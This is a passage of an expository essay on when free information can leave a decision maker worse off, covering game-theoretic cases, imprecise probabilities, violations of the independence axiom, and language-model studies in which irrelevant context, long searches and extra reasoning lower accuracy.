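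The seller can now offer the prosecutor a second investigation, which points to guilt for all 16 of the guilty defendants and for 16 of the 20 innocent ones. Each of those 32 is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge will convict them. The judge knows how both investigations work and draws the correct conclusion from each. The prosecutor lost 36 convictions because of the first investigation and is willing to pay the value of 32 convictions for the second.

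Milchtaich proves that the buyer's expected direct loss, which is the fall in his expected payoff before he buys anything more, is always at least as large as the seller's gain in revenue. Let U be the buyer's expected payoff given what he knows now, and V the highest expected payoff that further information could give him. The seller can charge V − U. A free sample can't raise V on average, because the seller could have included the same information in the paid version. So if the sample lets the seller charge more, it must lower U by at least the amount of the increase. For the prosecutor, U falls from 100 convictions to 64 and V falls from 100 to 96, so the seller can charge 32 instead of 0.

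In another example, two investors each put money into one of two firms. One firm will succeed and pay 1, which the investors split if both have chosen it, while the other will pay nothing. With no information, each investor picks a firm at random. At least one of them picks the right firm three times out of four, so their expected total is 0.75. If both knew which firm would succeed, their total would be 1, so they would jointly pay up to 0.25 to find out.

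The seller first gives two investors a free tip that is right two-thirds of the time. Both follow it, and their joint expected profit falls to 0.67. They will now pay 0.33 for the full answer, so the seller gains 0.08 and the investors' direct loss is also 0.08.

The two investors would be better off if both ignored the tip. But neither can trust the other to do so, because if one ignored it and chose at random, the other could expect 0.5 from following it, compared with 0.375 from also choosing at random.

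The strategy never works on a buyer whose decision involves no other players. By Good's theorem, a free sample can't lower his expected payoff, so it can't raise the seller's revenue. In the launch example, perfect information was worth 40 to the firm. If a seller first gave away the 70% test, the firm's expected payoff would rise from 20 to 30, and perfect information would then be worth only 30.

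The result requires that the buyer and seller start with the same probabilities and that the buyer cannot refuse the free sample. The prosecutor cannot refuse it because the seller can go straight to the judge. The buyer's payoff must depend only on the probabilities that people hold after the news, and the seller must receive all of the buyer's gain from the paid information, or a fixed share of it. The buyer must also believe that each offer is the last. Otherwise the prosecutor would expect another free report to undo the convictions he had just paid for.

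Milchtaich notes other recent work in which a free sample can benefit both sides if they start with different probabilities. That work may describe ordinary free samples better than this model does. His paper opens with a forecaster who posts daily weather forecasts for free and charges for hourly ones. A sailor who only wants to know when to go out is making a decision that involves no one else, so in this model the free forecast would not help the forecaster sell anything. The model fits better where the buyer has a judge, a rival or a customer who will react to the same news.

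### Politicians who know what voters know

Downs argued that studying the candidates isn't worth a voter's time, but he thought that a well-informed electorate would be good for the majority. In *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* (2014), the political scientists Scott Ashworth and Ethan Bueno de Mesquita dispute the second point. They use formal models to show that better-informed voters sometimes get better government and sometimes worse, because politicians change their behaviour in response to what voters know.

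A small example shows how voters can lose. Suppose that half of all politicians are competent, and that each politician can serve up to two terms. Competent politicians always provide good public services. Incompetent ones can do so only by working very hard, and they will work that hard only to win another term. Voters see the services but not whether the politician is competent.

An incompetent politician works hard in her first term because bad services would reveal her incompetence. Services are therefore good whoever is in office, and voters re-elect the incumbent because a challenger is no more likely to be competent. In the second term, an incompetent politician has no election to win and stops trying, so services are good half the time. Voters can expect 1.5 good terms out of two.

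Now suppose that everyone learns for free which politicians are competent. An incompetent incumbent worked hard when voters didn't know she was incompetent, but now she knows she will lose whatever she does, so she doesn't bother. First-term services are therefore good only half the time. Voters replace her with someone who has an even chance of being competent, which raises the chance of good services in the second term to 0.75. Over the two terms, voters can now expect 1.25 terms of good services.

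Voters would gain from the information if the second term mattered more than twice as much as the first, because choosing a competent politician would then matter more than getting an incompetent one to work.

A voter in this example has both reasons to do without information. She is rationally ignorant for the reason Downs gave, and she is harmed when the whole electorate is informed and politicians know it. Studying the incumbent by herself would not harm her, because no politician acts differently over one voter. A free and effortless broadcast to all voters would remove her reason for not studying but still leave her worse off. Ignoring the broadcast would not protect her, since the incumbent would respond to everyone else.

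### When extra information cannot hurt

In all these cases, the informed person would gain if nobody else knew they were informed. The farmer who secretly sees the forecast signs the deal only if her own farm will flood, so she ends up with either 68 or 100. The dealer who secretly knows which of his cars are bad sells those at $7,000 and keeps the good ones. If politicians did not know that voters could judge their competence, the incompetent ones would still work hard in their first term and then lose the election.

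| Who is informed | Nobody informed | Informed in secret | Informed, and others know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2 in Osborne's game | 2 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Car dealer, average gain | $1,000 | $2,500 | $500 |
| One of the farmers, equivalent certain wealth | 68 | 83 | 64 |
| Voters, expected good terms | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.25 |

Secrecy protects the informed player because the other players don't react, so the condition of Good's theorem that was missing now holds. Liu shows that this protection can fail in games where the players have only a range of probabilities for each state instead of an exact one.

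When one player gains by hiding what she knows, another usually loses. In Osborne's game, Player 1 gets 0 instead of 2 when he is deceived, so he has good reason to suspect that Player 2 is informed. If he puts the chance of that at s, he expects 2 × (1 − s) from B and 1 from T, so he keeps choosing B until s exceeds 1/2. He then switches to T, and her payoff drops from 3 to 0.3. An electorate can hardly keep its knowledge secret, because politicians read the same news and commission polls.

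A credible promise not to use the information also works, and doesn't require deceiving anyone. Player 2 could sign a contract to pay a penalty of more than 1 if she plays anything but L. The penalty exceeds the 1 she would gain by switching, so Player 1 can safely choose B if he has seen the contract. Both players then get 2, as they did when nobody knew the state, so the information neither helps nor harms her. A promise without a penalty would not be enough. The farmers' agreement protects them in the same way if they sign it before the forecast and a court will enforce it.

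Extra information is also harmless in a two-player game where one player's gain is always the other's loss, such as poker between two people. A player who gets the information can still play as she would have without it, so she can guarantee herself the same average payoff as before. Against a skilled opponent, she could not have expected more than that without the information. Osborne's game is different because both players can get 2 by cooperating, so Player 2 can end up worse off if Player 1 stops trusting her to play L.

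## Decision makers whose later choices depart from their plan

In games, free information did harm because other players reacted to it. Osborne, who devised the two-state game, wrote that a person who decides alone can't be worse off with more information, since she can ignore it. Wheeler calls this the received view and argues that it is wrong. In his counterexample, the decision maker loses because of what she herself will choose after seeing the information. She has no opponent, and seeing the information doesn't change the payoff of any act.

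### Beliefs without an exact number

Good's theorem assumes that the agent has an exact probability for every event that matters. Wheeler describes a case in which he lacks one. A ticket pays €100 if Germany wins the next football World Cup. He would buy a ticket for at most €10 and sell one for at least €90, but would do neither at prices in between. Someone with an exact probability of 0.4 would buy at any price below €40 and sell at any price above it.

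One way to represent Wheeler's attitude is with a set of probabilities, in this case every number from 0.1 to 0.9. An act then has a range of expected payoffs instead of one, so the agent needs a rule for comparing ranges. A cautious agent can choose the act whose lowest expected payoff is highest. This worst-case rule evaluates each act by the least favourable probability in the set, not by the worst possible outcome, so an agent that follows it will still accept a favourable bet on a fair coin.

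### A bet on Germany and a coin

Wheeler takes his example from a 1994 paper by the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld. An agent must choose between a sure loss of €0.50 and a bet on a fair coin and a football match, which are independent of each other. The agent wins €1 if the coin lands heads and Germany wins, or if it lands tails and Germany doesn't win. Otherwise the agent loses €1.

If Germany's chance is g, the agent wins the bet with probability

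0.5 × g + 0.5 × (1 − g) = 0.5

The unknown g cancels out, so the probability is exactly 0.5 even though the agent is very unsure about Germany. The agent takes the bet because its expected payoff of 0 is better than losing €0.50.

Suppose the agent sees the coin before choosing. After heads, it wins the bet only if Germany wins, which has a probability somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9. After tails, it wins only if Germany fails, which has the same range. Statisticians call it dilation when a precise probability becomes imprecise whatever the agent learns. The lowest expected payoff of the bet is now 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.80, which is worse than −0.50, so the agent takes the sure loss.

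Seeing the coin takes no money or effort but lowers the agent's expected payoff from €0 to −€0.50. The gross value of the information is therefore −€0.50, and an agent that foresaw this would pay up to €0.50 not to look.

An agent who takes the sure loss whether the coin lands heads or tails is certain to lose €0.50. Betting in both cases has an expected payoff of 0 under every probability in the set, so taking the sure loss is worse by any standard the agent accepts. The table shows how a cautious agent ends up doing so.

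| Germany's chance | Chance of winning the bet before the toss | After heads | After tails | Value of seeing the coin to someone sure of Germany's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

The agent guards against the possibility that Germany's chance is only 0.1 after heads and the possibility that it is 0.9 after tails, but the chance can't be both. Someone who was sure that it was 0.1 would take the sure loss after heads and bet after tails, for an average of 0.5 × (−0.50) + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.15. Good's theorem holds for her, as it does for anyone with an exact probability.

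Dilation does harm only if it changes what the agent does. If the alternative to the bet were a sure loss of €0.90, the agent would still bet after seeing the coin, since −€0.80 is better than −€0.90, and looking would make no difference.

### Keeping to the original plan

An agent that will see the coin can choose among four plans. The table gives each plan's range of expected payoffs, as the agent judges them before the toss.

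| Plan | Lowest expected payoff | Highest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Bet after either result | 0 | 0 |
| Bet after heads, take the sure loss after tails | −0.65 | 0.15 |
| Take the sure loss after heads, bet after tails | −0.65 | 0.15 |
| Take the sure loss after either result | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Under the worst-case rule, the best plan is to bet after either result. If the agent could commit to that plan, for example by signing for the bet before the toss, it could watch the coin and still expect 0. Because commitment removes all the harm, the harm comes only from dynamic inconsistency, meaning that the plan the agent judges best now conflicts with the choice it will make later.

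Savage's argument that a person is free to ignore an observation doesn't help this agent. The bet is still available after the toss and pays the same as before, so the agent could act as if it had never looked, but it won't want to.

In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern prove a more general result about ignoring what one observes. In their example, a doctor must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis after learning the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some parts of the city, but the doctor has no idea which. Suppose that one in three such patients has tuberculosis and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A doctor who ignores the address and always diagnoses flu is wrong a third of the time. If she instead updates every probability distribution she considers possible, the chance of tuberculosis could be anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever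 the address. Under the worst-case rule, she then picks a diagnosis by tossing a coin and is wrong half the time.

Grünwald and Halpern show that when an agent knows the overall probabilities but nothing about how they relate to the observation, no plan has a better worst case than ignoring the observation. But a doctor who knew even roughly how tuberculosis varied across the city could use the address to improve her diagnosis. They also point out that this kind of conflict between earlier and later choices can't arise for an agent that has a single probability distribution and updates it by conditionalisation.

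### Foresight or resolve

An agent that doesn't anticipate its own change of mind will look at the coin, expecting to bet, and then take the sure loss. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, recommend sophisticated choice, in which the agent works out what it will do after each result and treats that as a fact about the world, like another person's behaviour.

One example is Odysseus, who knows that the sirens' song will make him jump into the sea. He would most like to listen untied and stay on board, but he can't expect himself to do that. He has his crew avoid the information by stopping their ears with wax, and has them tie him to the mast so that he can hear the song without acting on it.

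An agent without a rope might still look at the coin and keep to its plan because it was the best plan. Decision theorists call such an agent resolute. Ye proves in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* that more free evidence is never worse for an agent that is certain to follow the plan it judged best beforehand. The proof doesn't require expected utility. Like Savage's argument, it relies on the fact that every plan available with less evidence is still available with more.

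This also applies when one source is merely more reliable than another. Someone with a weather forecast that is right 90% of the time can imitate a user of an 80% forecast by acting against hers one time in eight. She then carries an umbrella on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. She has no reason to do this, but because she could, the better forecast can't leave her with a worse plan.

Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to be resolute. Opponents argue that an earlier plan is irrelevant when the agent has to choose. An agent that has seen heads now believes that the bet's expected payoff could be as low as −0.80, and it seems odd to accept such a bet because of what it thought a minute ago. In the coin example, though, the resolute agent has the better case. It learned nothing from the coin about Germany, which was the only thing it was unsure about, and abandoning the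 plan loses €0.50 whichever way the coin lands. However, an agent can't make itself resolute just by recognizing that it would be better off that way. If it expects to abandon its plan, it should find a way to bind itself or avoid looking at the coin.

Anyone with an exact probability for Germany would be at least as well off seeing the coin, so every probability in the agent's set appears to favour looking. Bradley and Steele answer this by treating the set as a committee in which each member has an exact probability. A member who thinks Germany's chance is 0.1 wants to see the coin only if she will then decide what to do. She knows that after tails, when she would want to bet, the committee will follow the member who thinks Germany's chance is 0.9, so she too should vote against looking.

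### Wakker's argument

The worst-case rule is one of several alternatives to expected utility. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argued that any alternative that violates the independence condition leads to the same trouble. This condition requires someone who prefers one lottery to another to also prefer a given chance of the first to the same chance of the second, provided that she would otherwise get the same thing in both cases.

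Many people violate the independence axiom. Suppose a woman prefers a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but also prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The chances in the second choice are a quarter of those in the first, so independence requires her to prefer the $3,000 in both cases.

Now suppose she enters a draw with a one in four chance of getting through. If she gets through, she receives her choice of the certain $3,000 or the 80% chance of $4,000, and if she doesn't, she receives nothing. If she has to choose her prize before knowing the result of the draw, she chooses the gamble, which gives her a 20% chance of $4,000 overall. If she is told first that she is through, she takes the certain $3,000. Agreeing to be told the result therefore amounts to choosing a 25% chance of $3,000, which she likes less, so she will ask not to be told, even though the information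 is free.

Ye gives a numerical example for an agent that follows the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory. The agent values a lottery by starting with its worst payoff and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of getting at least that much. A risk-averse agent might use the square of the chance as the weight. Lottery 1 in the table is then worth 0 + 1 × (1/2)² + 1 × (1/6)² = 0.28.

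| | State 1 (probability 1/6) | State 2 (probability 1/3) | State 3 (probability 1/2) | Value now | Value after ruling out state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| Lottery 2 | −1 | 4 | 0 | 0.14 | 1.22 |

Without information, the agent chooses lottery 1. If it first learns whether state 3 holds, it switches to lottery 2 when state 3 is ruled out. When state 3 holds, both lotteries pay nothing. Learning is therefore equivalent to choosing lottery 2 now, so its gross value is 0.14 − 0.28 = −0.14. An agent that maximised expected utility would choose lottery 2 with or without the information, so the information would have no value to it.

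Some experimental evidence is consistent with this. *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior* (Dillenberger, 2010) cites findings that people are more risk averse when they see a risk resolve gradually. Such people have a reason to avoid partial news, though they may dislike the suspense rather than be thinking about their later choices.

One objection to Wakker is that the woman could hear the result of the draw and still keep to the gamble as planned. He replied that she can't commit to her later choice in advance. He assumes only that she can predict it, and accepts that she might regret what she predicts. His argument therefore applies to people who can't commit themselves. Similarly, the coin does no harm to an agent that has already signed for the bet.

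Wakker concluded that violating independence is irrational because he thought a rational person should always welcome free information. He knew that people have ordinary reasons to refuse it, such as fear of bad news or of becoming responsible for something. He thought a proper description of the decision should include these reasons among its consequences, which would explain the refusal without a violation of independence. He admitted that this can make the argument look circular.

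### Three replies from 1989

Violating independence can make free information harmful, but Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, showed that it doesn't always give someone reason to refuse information. Wakker's case needs a single draw that decides whether the prizes are still available. If each prize had its own one-in-four draw, the woman could wait for both results and choose a prize that was still available. She would then have a 25% chance of $3,000 and a further 15% chance of $4,000, which she would surely prefer to a 20% chance of $4,000.

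David Kelsey, in the same Commentaries, questioned whether refusing free information is irrational. He imagined a test for a gene that would kill him at about 40. Like Savage's sick man, he might prefer not to know, even if the result would not change anything he could do. Wakker answered that knowing the result probably changes how good the remaining years are. Committing to a plan would therefore not help Kelsey, who would act the same way with or without the test.

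Irving LaValle agreed with Wakker and described what a person would need to do to violate independence and still plan ahead sensibly. Independence lets her work out the best choice for one possible future without considering the others. Without it, the woman in the draw would have to remember, once she was through, how likely she had been to fail, because that is what made the gamble the right choice. LaValle thought that to be confident in any plan, such a person would need to take account of everything in the future that mattered to her. This is a serious practical objection to relying on resolve as a general remedy, although it hardly matters for a single bet on a coin.

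### Permitted but never required

Bradley and Steele want to keep imprecise probabilities without accepting that rationality could require an agent to pay to avoid free evidence. They doubt that this money could be well spent, since a sensible person would just ignore unhelpful evidence. They therefore blame the worst-case rule for this implication.

In one example, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how the colors are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a fair coin to pick an urn and then draws a marble from it. A bet pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The chance of black is 0.5 however the marbles are divided, so the bet has an expected value of 1. Once the agent learns which urn the coin picked, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that follows the worst-case rule then refuses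 the bet and gets 0, so it would pay up to 1 not to learn which urn was picked.

Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, which excludes an act only if some other act is better under every probability in the set. After learning the urn, the agent may bet or not, because betting is better if the urn is mostly black and worse if it is mostly white. The agent can't predict which it will do. Suppose all the black marbles are in urn X. An agent that learns the urn expects 1.5 if it bets only on urn X, 1 if it always bets, 0 if it never bets and −0.5 if it bets only on urn Y. Without learning, it expects 1. Learning could turn out better or worse than that, so the rule permits both learning and declining to learn.

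They prove that learning free evidence is always permissible under this rule. By Good's theorem, for each probability in the set, a best response to the evidence does at least as well as not learning. The rule permits that response, so not learning is never better than everything the agent might do after learning.

This permission is very broad, however. In the urn example, the rule forbids paying to stay ignorant only when the fee is more than 1.5. An agent may therefore pay 1.4 to avoid free evidence about a bet worth 1. A follower of the worst-case rule would never pay that much. The rule avoids requiring agents to refuse evidence, but it does so by allowing some very poor decisions.

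Bradley and Steele reply that no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities does better. Wakker showed that a rule that violates independence can require an agent to refuse free evidence. Bradley and Steele's rule instead drops the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of options, and they think that dropping it inevitably means an agent is sometimes permitted to avoid evidence. Someone who thinks that paying to avoid free evidence is always irrational will see this as a reason to insist on exact probabilities. Bradley and Steele consider that a last resort, because they think people often lack the evidence to justify an exact number.

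### An agent that doubts its own reasoning

An agent with exact probabilities who maximizes expected utility can face the same problem, as Neth shows in *Rational Aversion to Information*. Good's theorem requires the agent to be certain that it will update correctly, and few people have good grounds for this certainty. In Neth's example, Ann can bet on the second of two tosses of a fair coin, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong, or play safe and get nothing. She plays safe if she doesn't see the first toss. If she sees it, there is a probability ε that she will commit the gambler's fallacy, become 90% sure that the second toss will be the opposite of the first, and make a bet with an expected payoff of −$0.50. Seeing the first toss is therefore worth −ε/2 to her. In a second version, the coin may be biased, so the first toss is useful evidence about the second, but Ann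 may read too much into it and make a reckless bet instead of a modest one. She should refuse to look if she thinks the chance of this is more than 1/7. Neth proves that even the slightest doubt about updating correctly makes refusal the only rational choice in some decision, whether or not the agent would actually make a mistake, provided that the possible errors aren't related to which act is really best. Neth concludes that critics of other decision theories can't simply object that those theories lead people to refuse free information, because expected utility theory sometimes does too. If Ann could bind herself beforehand to play safe in the first version, or to make only the modest bet in the second, she could look at the first toss without the risk of acting on a mistaken update.

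## Language models that do worse with more text or more reasoning

Savage's shopper can taste the grapes and still buy what she would have bought without tasting them. A language model may be unable to set information aside like this, because it calculates every word of its answer from its context, which is all the text available to it at that moment, including anything irrelevant to the question. If a page of irrelevant text makes the model get a question wrong that it would otherwise have answered correctly, the page's gross value is negative. If the model still answers correctly but takes longer, the page only wastes time.

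### Filler that a model cannot read

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested five models released in 2024 and early 2025, which newer ones have long since overtaken. They started with short problems that such models usually solve: adding three of fifty listed numbers, school mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions and small programming tasks. They then inserted up to 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of filler, taken from essays by the investor Paul Graham, between each problem's facts and its question.

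A model might do worse simply because it can't find the facts in so much text. To check this, Du and colleagues had the two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, copy out the facts and the question, and counted only exact copies. With 30,000 tokens, Llama copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems correctly, yet its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. They report losses of between 13.9% and 85%, though this range can't include all the results for the three closed models, some of which lost much less.

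The researchers then made the filler easier to ignore. When they replaced the essays with blank space, Llama still lost 48 percentage points on the addition task and Mistral lost 30 on school mathematics. In the most extreme version, they blocked the models from reading the filler at all, so each model read the same words as in the short problem and only the distance between the facts and the question was greater.

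| Accuracy | Llama, no filler | Llama, 30,000 unreadable tokens | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, 30,000 unreadable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 97% | 47% | 66% | 32% |
| School mathematics | 86% | 67% | 65% | 49% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 63% | 42% | 54% | 42% |
| Programming | 57% | 7% | 35% | 27% |

Unreadable filler contains no information, so the models can't have misunderstood it. Du and colleagues link the damage to a bias about word position that models pick up in training. When the researchers put the blank space before both the facts and the question, Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17, so the distance between the facts and the question can't fully explain the damage.

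These results show harm, because the models do worse even when they disregard the filler as completely as possible. If a right answer earns 1, the unreadable filler has a gross value of −0.5 to Llama on the addition task. Good's theorem doesn't apply to Llama here, because the filler changes the calculation that produces the answer, so Llama can't give the answer it would have given to the short problem.

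Some models come much closer to having this freedom. In the researchers' tests with blank space, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 added the numbers perfectly at every length. On school mathematics, GPT-4o lost 7 points with 30,000 tokens of blank space, but Gemini gained 6. The copying test covered only the open models, so trouble finding the facts is harder to rule out as a cause of GPT-4o's loss.

As a remedy, Du and colleagues had the model copy out the relevant facts and then solve the problem in a fresh context containing only those facts and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 36% to 67%, close to its 71% without filler. For GPT-4o, the gain on questions about a set of documents was at most 4 points. The fresh context lets the model solve the problem largely without interference from the essays, but the method takes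 an extra call and works only if the model can pick out the right facts.

### How a stray sentence weakens the right answer

A model that reads "The capital of Germany is" should continue with "Berlin". The model gives every possible next token a score, and a higher score makes the token more likely. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, measured how the score of "Berlin" changes when another sentence comes before the prompt. The last column below converts each change into a change in the odds of "Berlin" against a word whose score stays the same.

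| Sentence placed first | Change in the score of "Berlin" | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 | 122 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 | 6 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 | 0.82 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 | 0.33 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 | 0.10 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 | 0.07 |

A five-word remark about computers does almost as much damage as a false statement of the answer. A sensible reader might become less confident in Berlin after reading the false sentence about Munich, since it is at least presented as evidence, but the remark about computers gives no reason for doubt.

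Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the damage to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the point where the model predicts the next one. Each head divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens. When the irrelevant sentence comes first, some heads move part of their attention from the question to that sentence. They then add support for words related to computers, but "Berlin" loses support mainly because the same heads carry less information from the question. The model still has its information about Germany, but less of it reaches the answer.

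Sims's agent also has limited attention, but it ignores facts that couldn't affect its choice. These heads give such facts some attention, and the model can't prevent it.

The researchers blocked about ten of the model's attention heads, roughly 1% of the total, from reading the added text, so those heads' attention shifted to the rest of the input. A head that had given 40% of its attention to the added text would then attend to the rest 1.67 (1/0.6) times as strongly. On four sets of questions not used to select the heads, blocking the ten heads restored an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text and kept most of the benefit of helpful text. Blocking twenty heads, including some that also read useful text, restored only 31%.

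This supports the conclusion that irrelevant text harms some models' performance. But the models were small, with about 7 billion parameters in the main tests, and had not been trained to act as assistants. Blocking the heads also requires access to the model's internals and someone to mark the added context.

### Long searches that end too early

An agent that searches the web accumulates irrelevant text without researchers adding it, because every query, page and dead end stays in its context. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with four open models: GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5. Their context windows, the most text they can take in at once, hold between 200,000 and 256,000 tokens. The models had up to 100 turns to answer questions about hard-to-find facts.

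As the searches grew longer, more of them ended with the model giving up, or giving a wrong answer after stating unresolved doubts in its reasoning. This happened long before the context window was full, and also on questions that the same model usually got right when it tried again. On 100 questions from a test called BrowseComp, 53% of Qwen3.5's searches and 58% of GLM-4.7's ended in one of these ways. These agents seem to stop too soon even though their search tool works, unlike Zhang and colleagues' agents, which kept using a broken one for too long.

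The models may stop because failed attempts pile up in the context. Among GLM-4.7's searches of similar length, those with a larger share of failed steps were more likely to end this way. This is weak evidence, because a hard question produces both more failed steps and more reasons to give up. Changing the context is a better test. Xia and colleagues found that removing old text from Qwen3.5's context had a large effect on these endings, while telling it to continue searching reduced them only from 53.4% to 53.0%.

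| What happened to old text (Qwen3.5, BrowseComp) | Accuracy | Tool calls per question | Gave up, or was unsure and wrong | Never answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it stayed | 35.0% | 21.7 | 53.4% | 0% |
| Older search results removed | 43.8% | 40.5 | 33.8% | 4.2% |
| Compaction at 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 57.7 | 2.4% | 38.0% |
| Older results removed, plus compaction | 48.2% | 46.8 | 16.2% | 17.6% |
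| Sub-agents did the searching | 54.0% | 57.4 | 6.4% | 30.4% |

Compaction replaces part of the context with a shorter summary. The sub-agents in the last row each worked in a separate context and returned only a summary to the main agent. Using sub-agents was the best method for Qwen3.5, but GLM-4.7 did better with compaction (49.0%) than with sub-agents (44.0%).

The methods that raised accuracy also made the agent search about two to three times as much, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from a cleaner context. Xia and colleagues describe these methods as ways of getting the model to do more work, and more work helps even without changes to the context. When they ran Qwen3.5's ordinary search eight times on each question (about 174 tool calls) and took the most common answer, accuracy rose to 52.7%. It rose to 62.3% when they first discarded the runs that ended in doubt.

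They also compared the two approaches at equal numbers of tool calls. Managing the context did better on BrowseComp and on a similar test with a fixed collection of documents. On a third test, where the models gave up less often, repeating the ordinary search did as well or better. So where models often give up, the extra searches alone don't seem to explain the benefit of a cleaner context.

Whether Qwen3.5 was wrong to stop depends on what a tool call costs. Sub-agents raised its accuracy by 19 percentage points with 35.7 extra calls, or about half a point per call, so the extra searching is worthwhile only if a call costs less than about 0.5% of the value of a right answer. In the experiment with the broken search tool, each call cost 5% of that value. At that price, the extra calls would cost 1.79 times the value of a right answer and gain only 0.19 times that value, so an agent that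 gave up early would be rationally ignorant. At a much lower price, giving up early is a mistake, and the record of failed searches helps cause it. How much of the lost accuracy is harm remains unclear, because the study can't fully separate the effect of the text from that of the extra searching.

### Steps or length

Mittal (September 2026) argues in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* that agents fail at long tasks because of the number of steps, and that cutting the context makes things worse. This is nearly the opposite of the earlier conclusion about shortening the context.

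An agent can fail at long tasks even when none of the text it reads is harmful. If it gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes two steps 90% of the time, 16 steps 44% of the time and 32 steps 19% of the time. In one of Mittal's tasks, the model had to follow a hidden chain by using a tool to look up each link. DeepSeek-V3 always succeeded with four links, but succeeded 67% of the time with eight and 27% with 16.

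The context also grows with every step, so Mittal tried to separate the effect of a longer context from the effect of more steps. Nine models from 2024 and 2025 carried out series of operations, such as updating several account balances, in which an early mistake makes later results wrong. Each model did the same operations in three ways. The table shows how doubling the number of operations changes the odds of success, calculated from Mittal's results.

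| How the model received the operations | Odds of success after doubling |
|---|---|
| One per turn, with the full history | 0.64 times as high |
| One per turn, with a shortened history | 0.50 times as high |
| All in one prompt | 0.67 times as high |

The models did best with the full history at every task length. With a shortened history, their success fell significantly faster as the tasks grew. Giving them everything in one prompt lowered their success from the start, but made no clear difference to how fast it fell.

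This result is consistent with the filler experiments, because Du and colleagues added useless text to a problem of fixed difficulty, while Mittal removed text that the model might need. Mistakes caused by missing information don't show that length is harmless. To show that, Mittal would have had to add useless text without adding steps, which none of the three conditions did.

Differences in the text's value can also explain why compaction helped Xia and colleagues' agents and hurt Mittal's. A search agent's old context consists mostly of pages that didn't contain the answer, and the agent can look up anything useful it loses. But an account's running balance exists only in the context, or in a summary that may have got it wrong. Mittal's result is therefore evidence that the models' own records have positive gross value to them, as Good's theorem suggests useful information should.

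Mittal's exact figures warrant caution because the tasks are artificial and the study has a single author. Mittal also forecasts a 42% success rate on eight-step tasks from an average reliability of 0.61 per step, although 0.61 to the eighth power is only 2%. The finding that models do badly without records they need is still plausible.

### Reasoning past the right answer

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so it also fills its context with its own text. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, examined whether such models reach the right answer and then lose it. At each line break in the reasoning, they inserted a sentence in which the model appears to have suddenly found the answer, and recorded the answer it then gave. Most of the tests used five models that work with both pictures and text.

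They distinguish two kinds of overthinking, both of which occur when a model has the right answer and continues to reason. In verbose overthinking, the model still ends with the right answer, while in harmful overthinking it ends with a wrong one. One model correctly counted six missing bricks in a picture, then decided that only two were missing on the right-hand side and changed its answer to five. Most of the lost answers involved a misread picture or a faulty inference, and arithmetic mistakes were much less common.

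Verbose overthinking only wastes computation. The extra steps don't change the answer, so their value of computation is negative by the amount of resources they use. DualMind-VLM, a model trained to decide whether a question needs reasoning, wrote about five unnecessary steps per question, while R1-VL wrote at least three times as many.

Harmful overthinking occurred at a rate of 0.11 on multiple-choice questions and 0.24 on questions where the model had to produce its own answer. These rates count only the right answers lost through reasoning, not those gained. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the text-only model Qwen3 was right 37.0% of the time when it had to answer immediately and 55.8% of the time after reasoning in full. That is a net gain of 18.8 points, even though it lost a right answer on 22.1% of the questions. Like the 70% test in the launch example, reasoning can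 be worthwhile even though it leads to a worse result in many individual cases.

If models reason too long, stopping them earlier might prevent both kinds of overthinking. Caldarella and colleagues tried stopping a model once its answer had stayed the same for either two or five steps in a row.

| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Average number of steps | Reported rate of harmful overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|
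| None | 66.5% | 17.2 | 10.1% |
| Same answer for five steps | 64.3% | 8.9 | 18.4% |
| Same answer for two steps | 63.2% | 5.1 | 14.1% |

The stopping rules cut the reasoning by at least half, but accuracy fell slightly and the reported rate of harmful overthinking rose. A rule could raise that rate somewhat by stopping a model while it is temporarily wrong and would have recovered, but that doesn't explain an increase this large. Accuracy plus the harmful rate is the share of questions on which the model had the right answer at some point. Stopping the same reasoning sooner can't raise that share, yet it rose from 76.6% with no rule to 82.7% with the five-step rule. The researchers may have used different samples or counted differently, so the drop in accuracy is the safer evidence that stopping early didn't keep models from losing correct answers.

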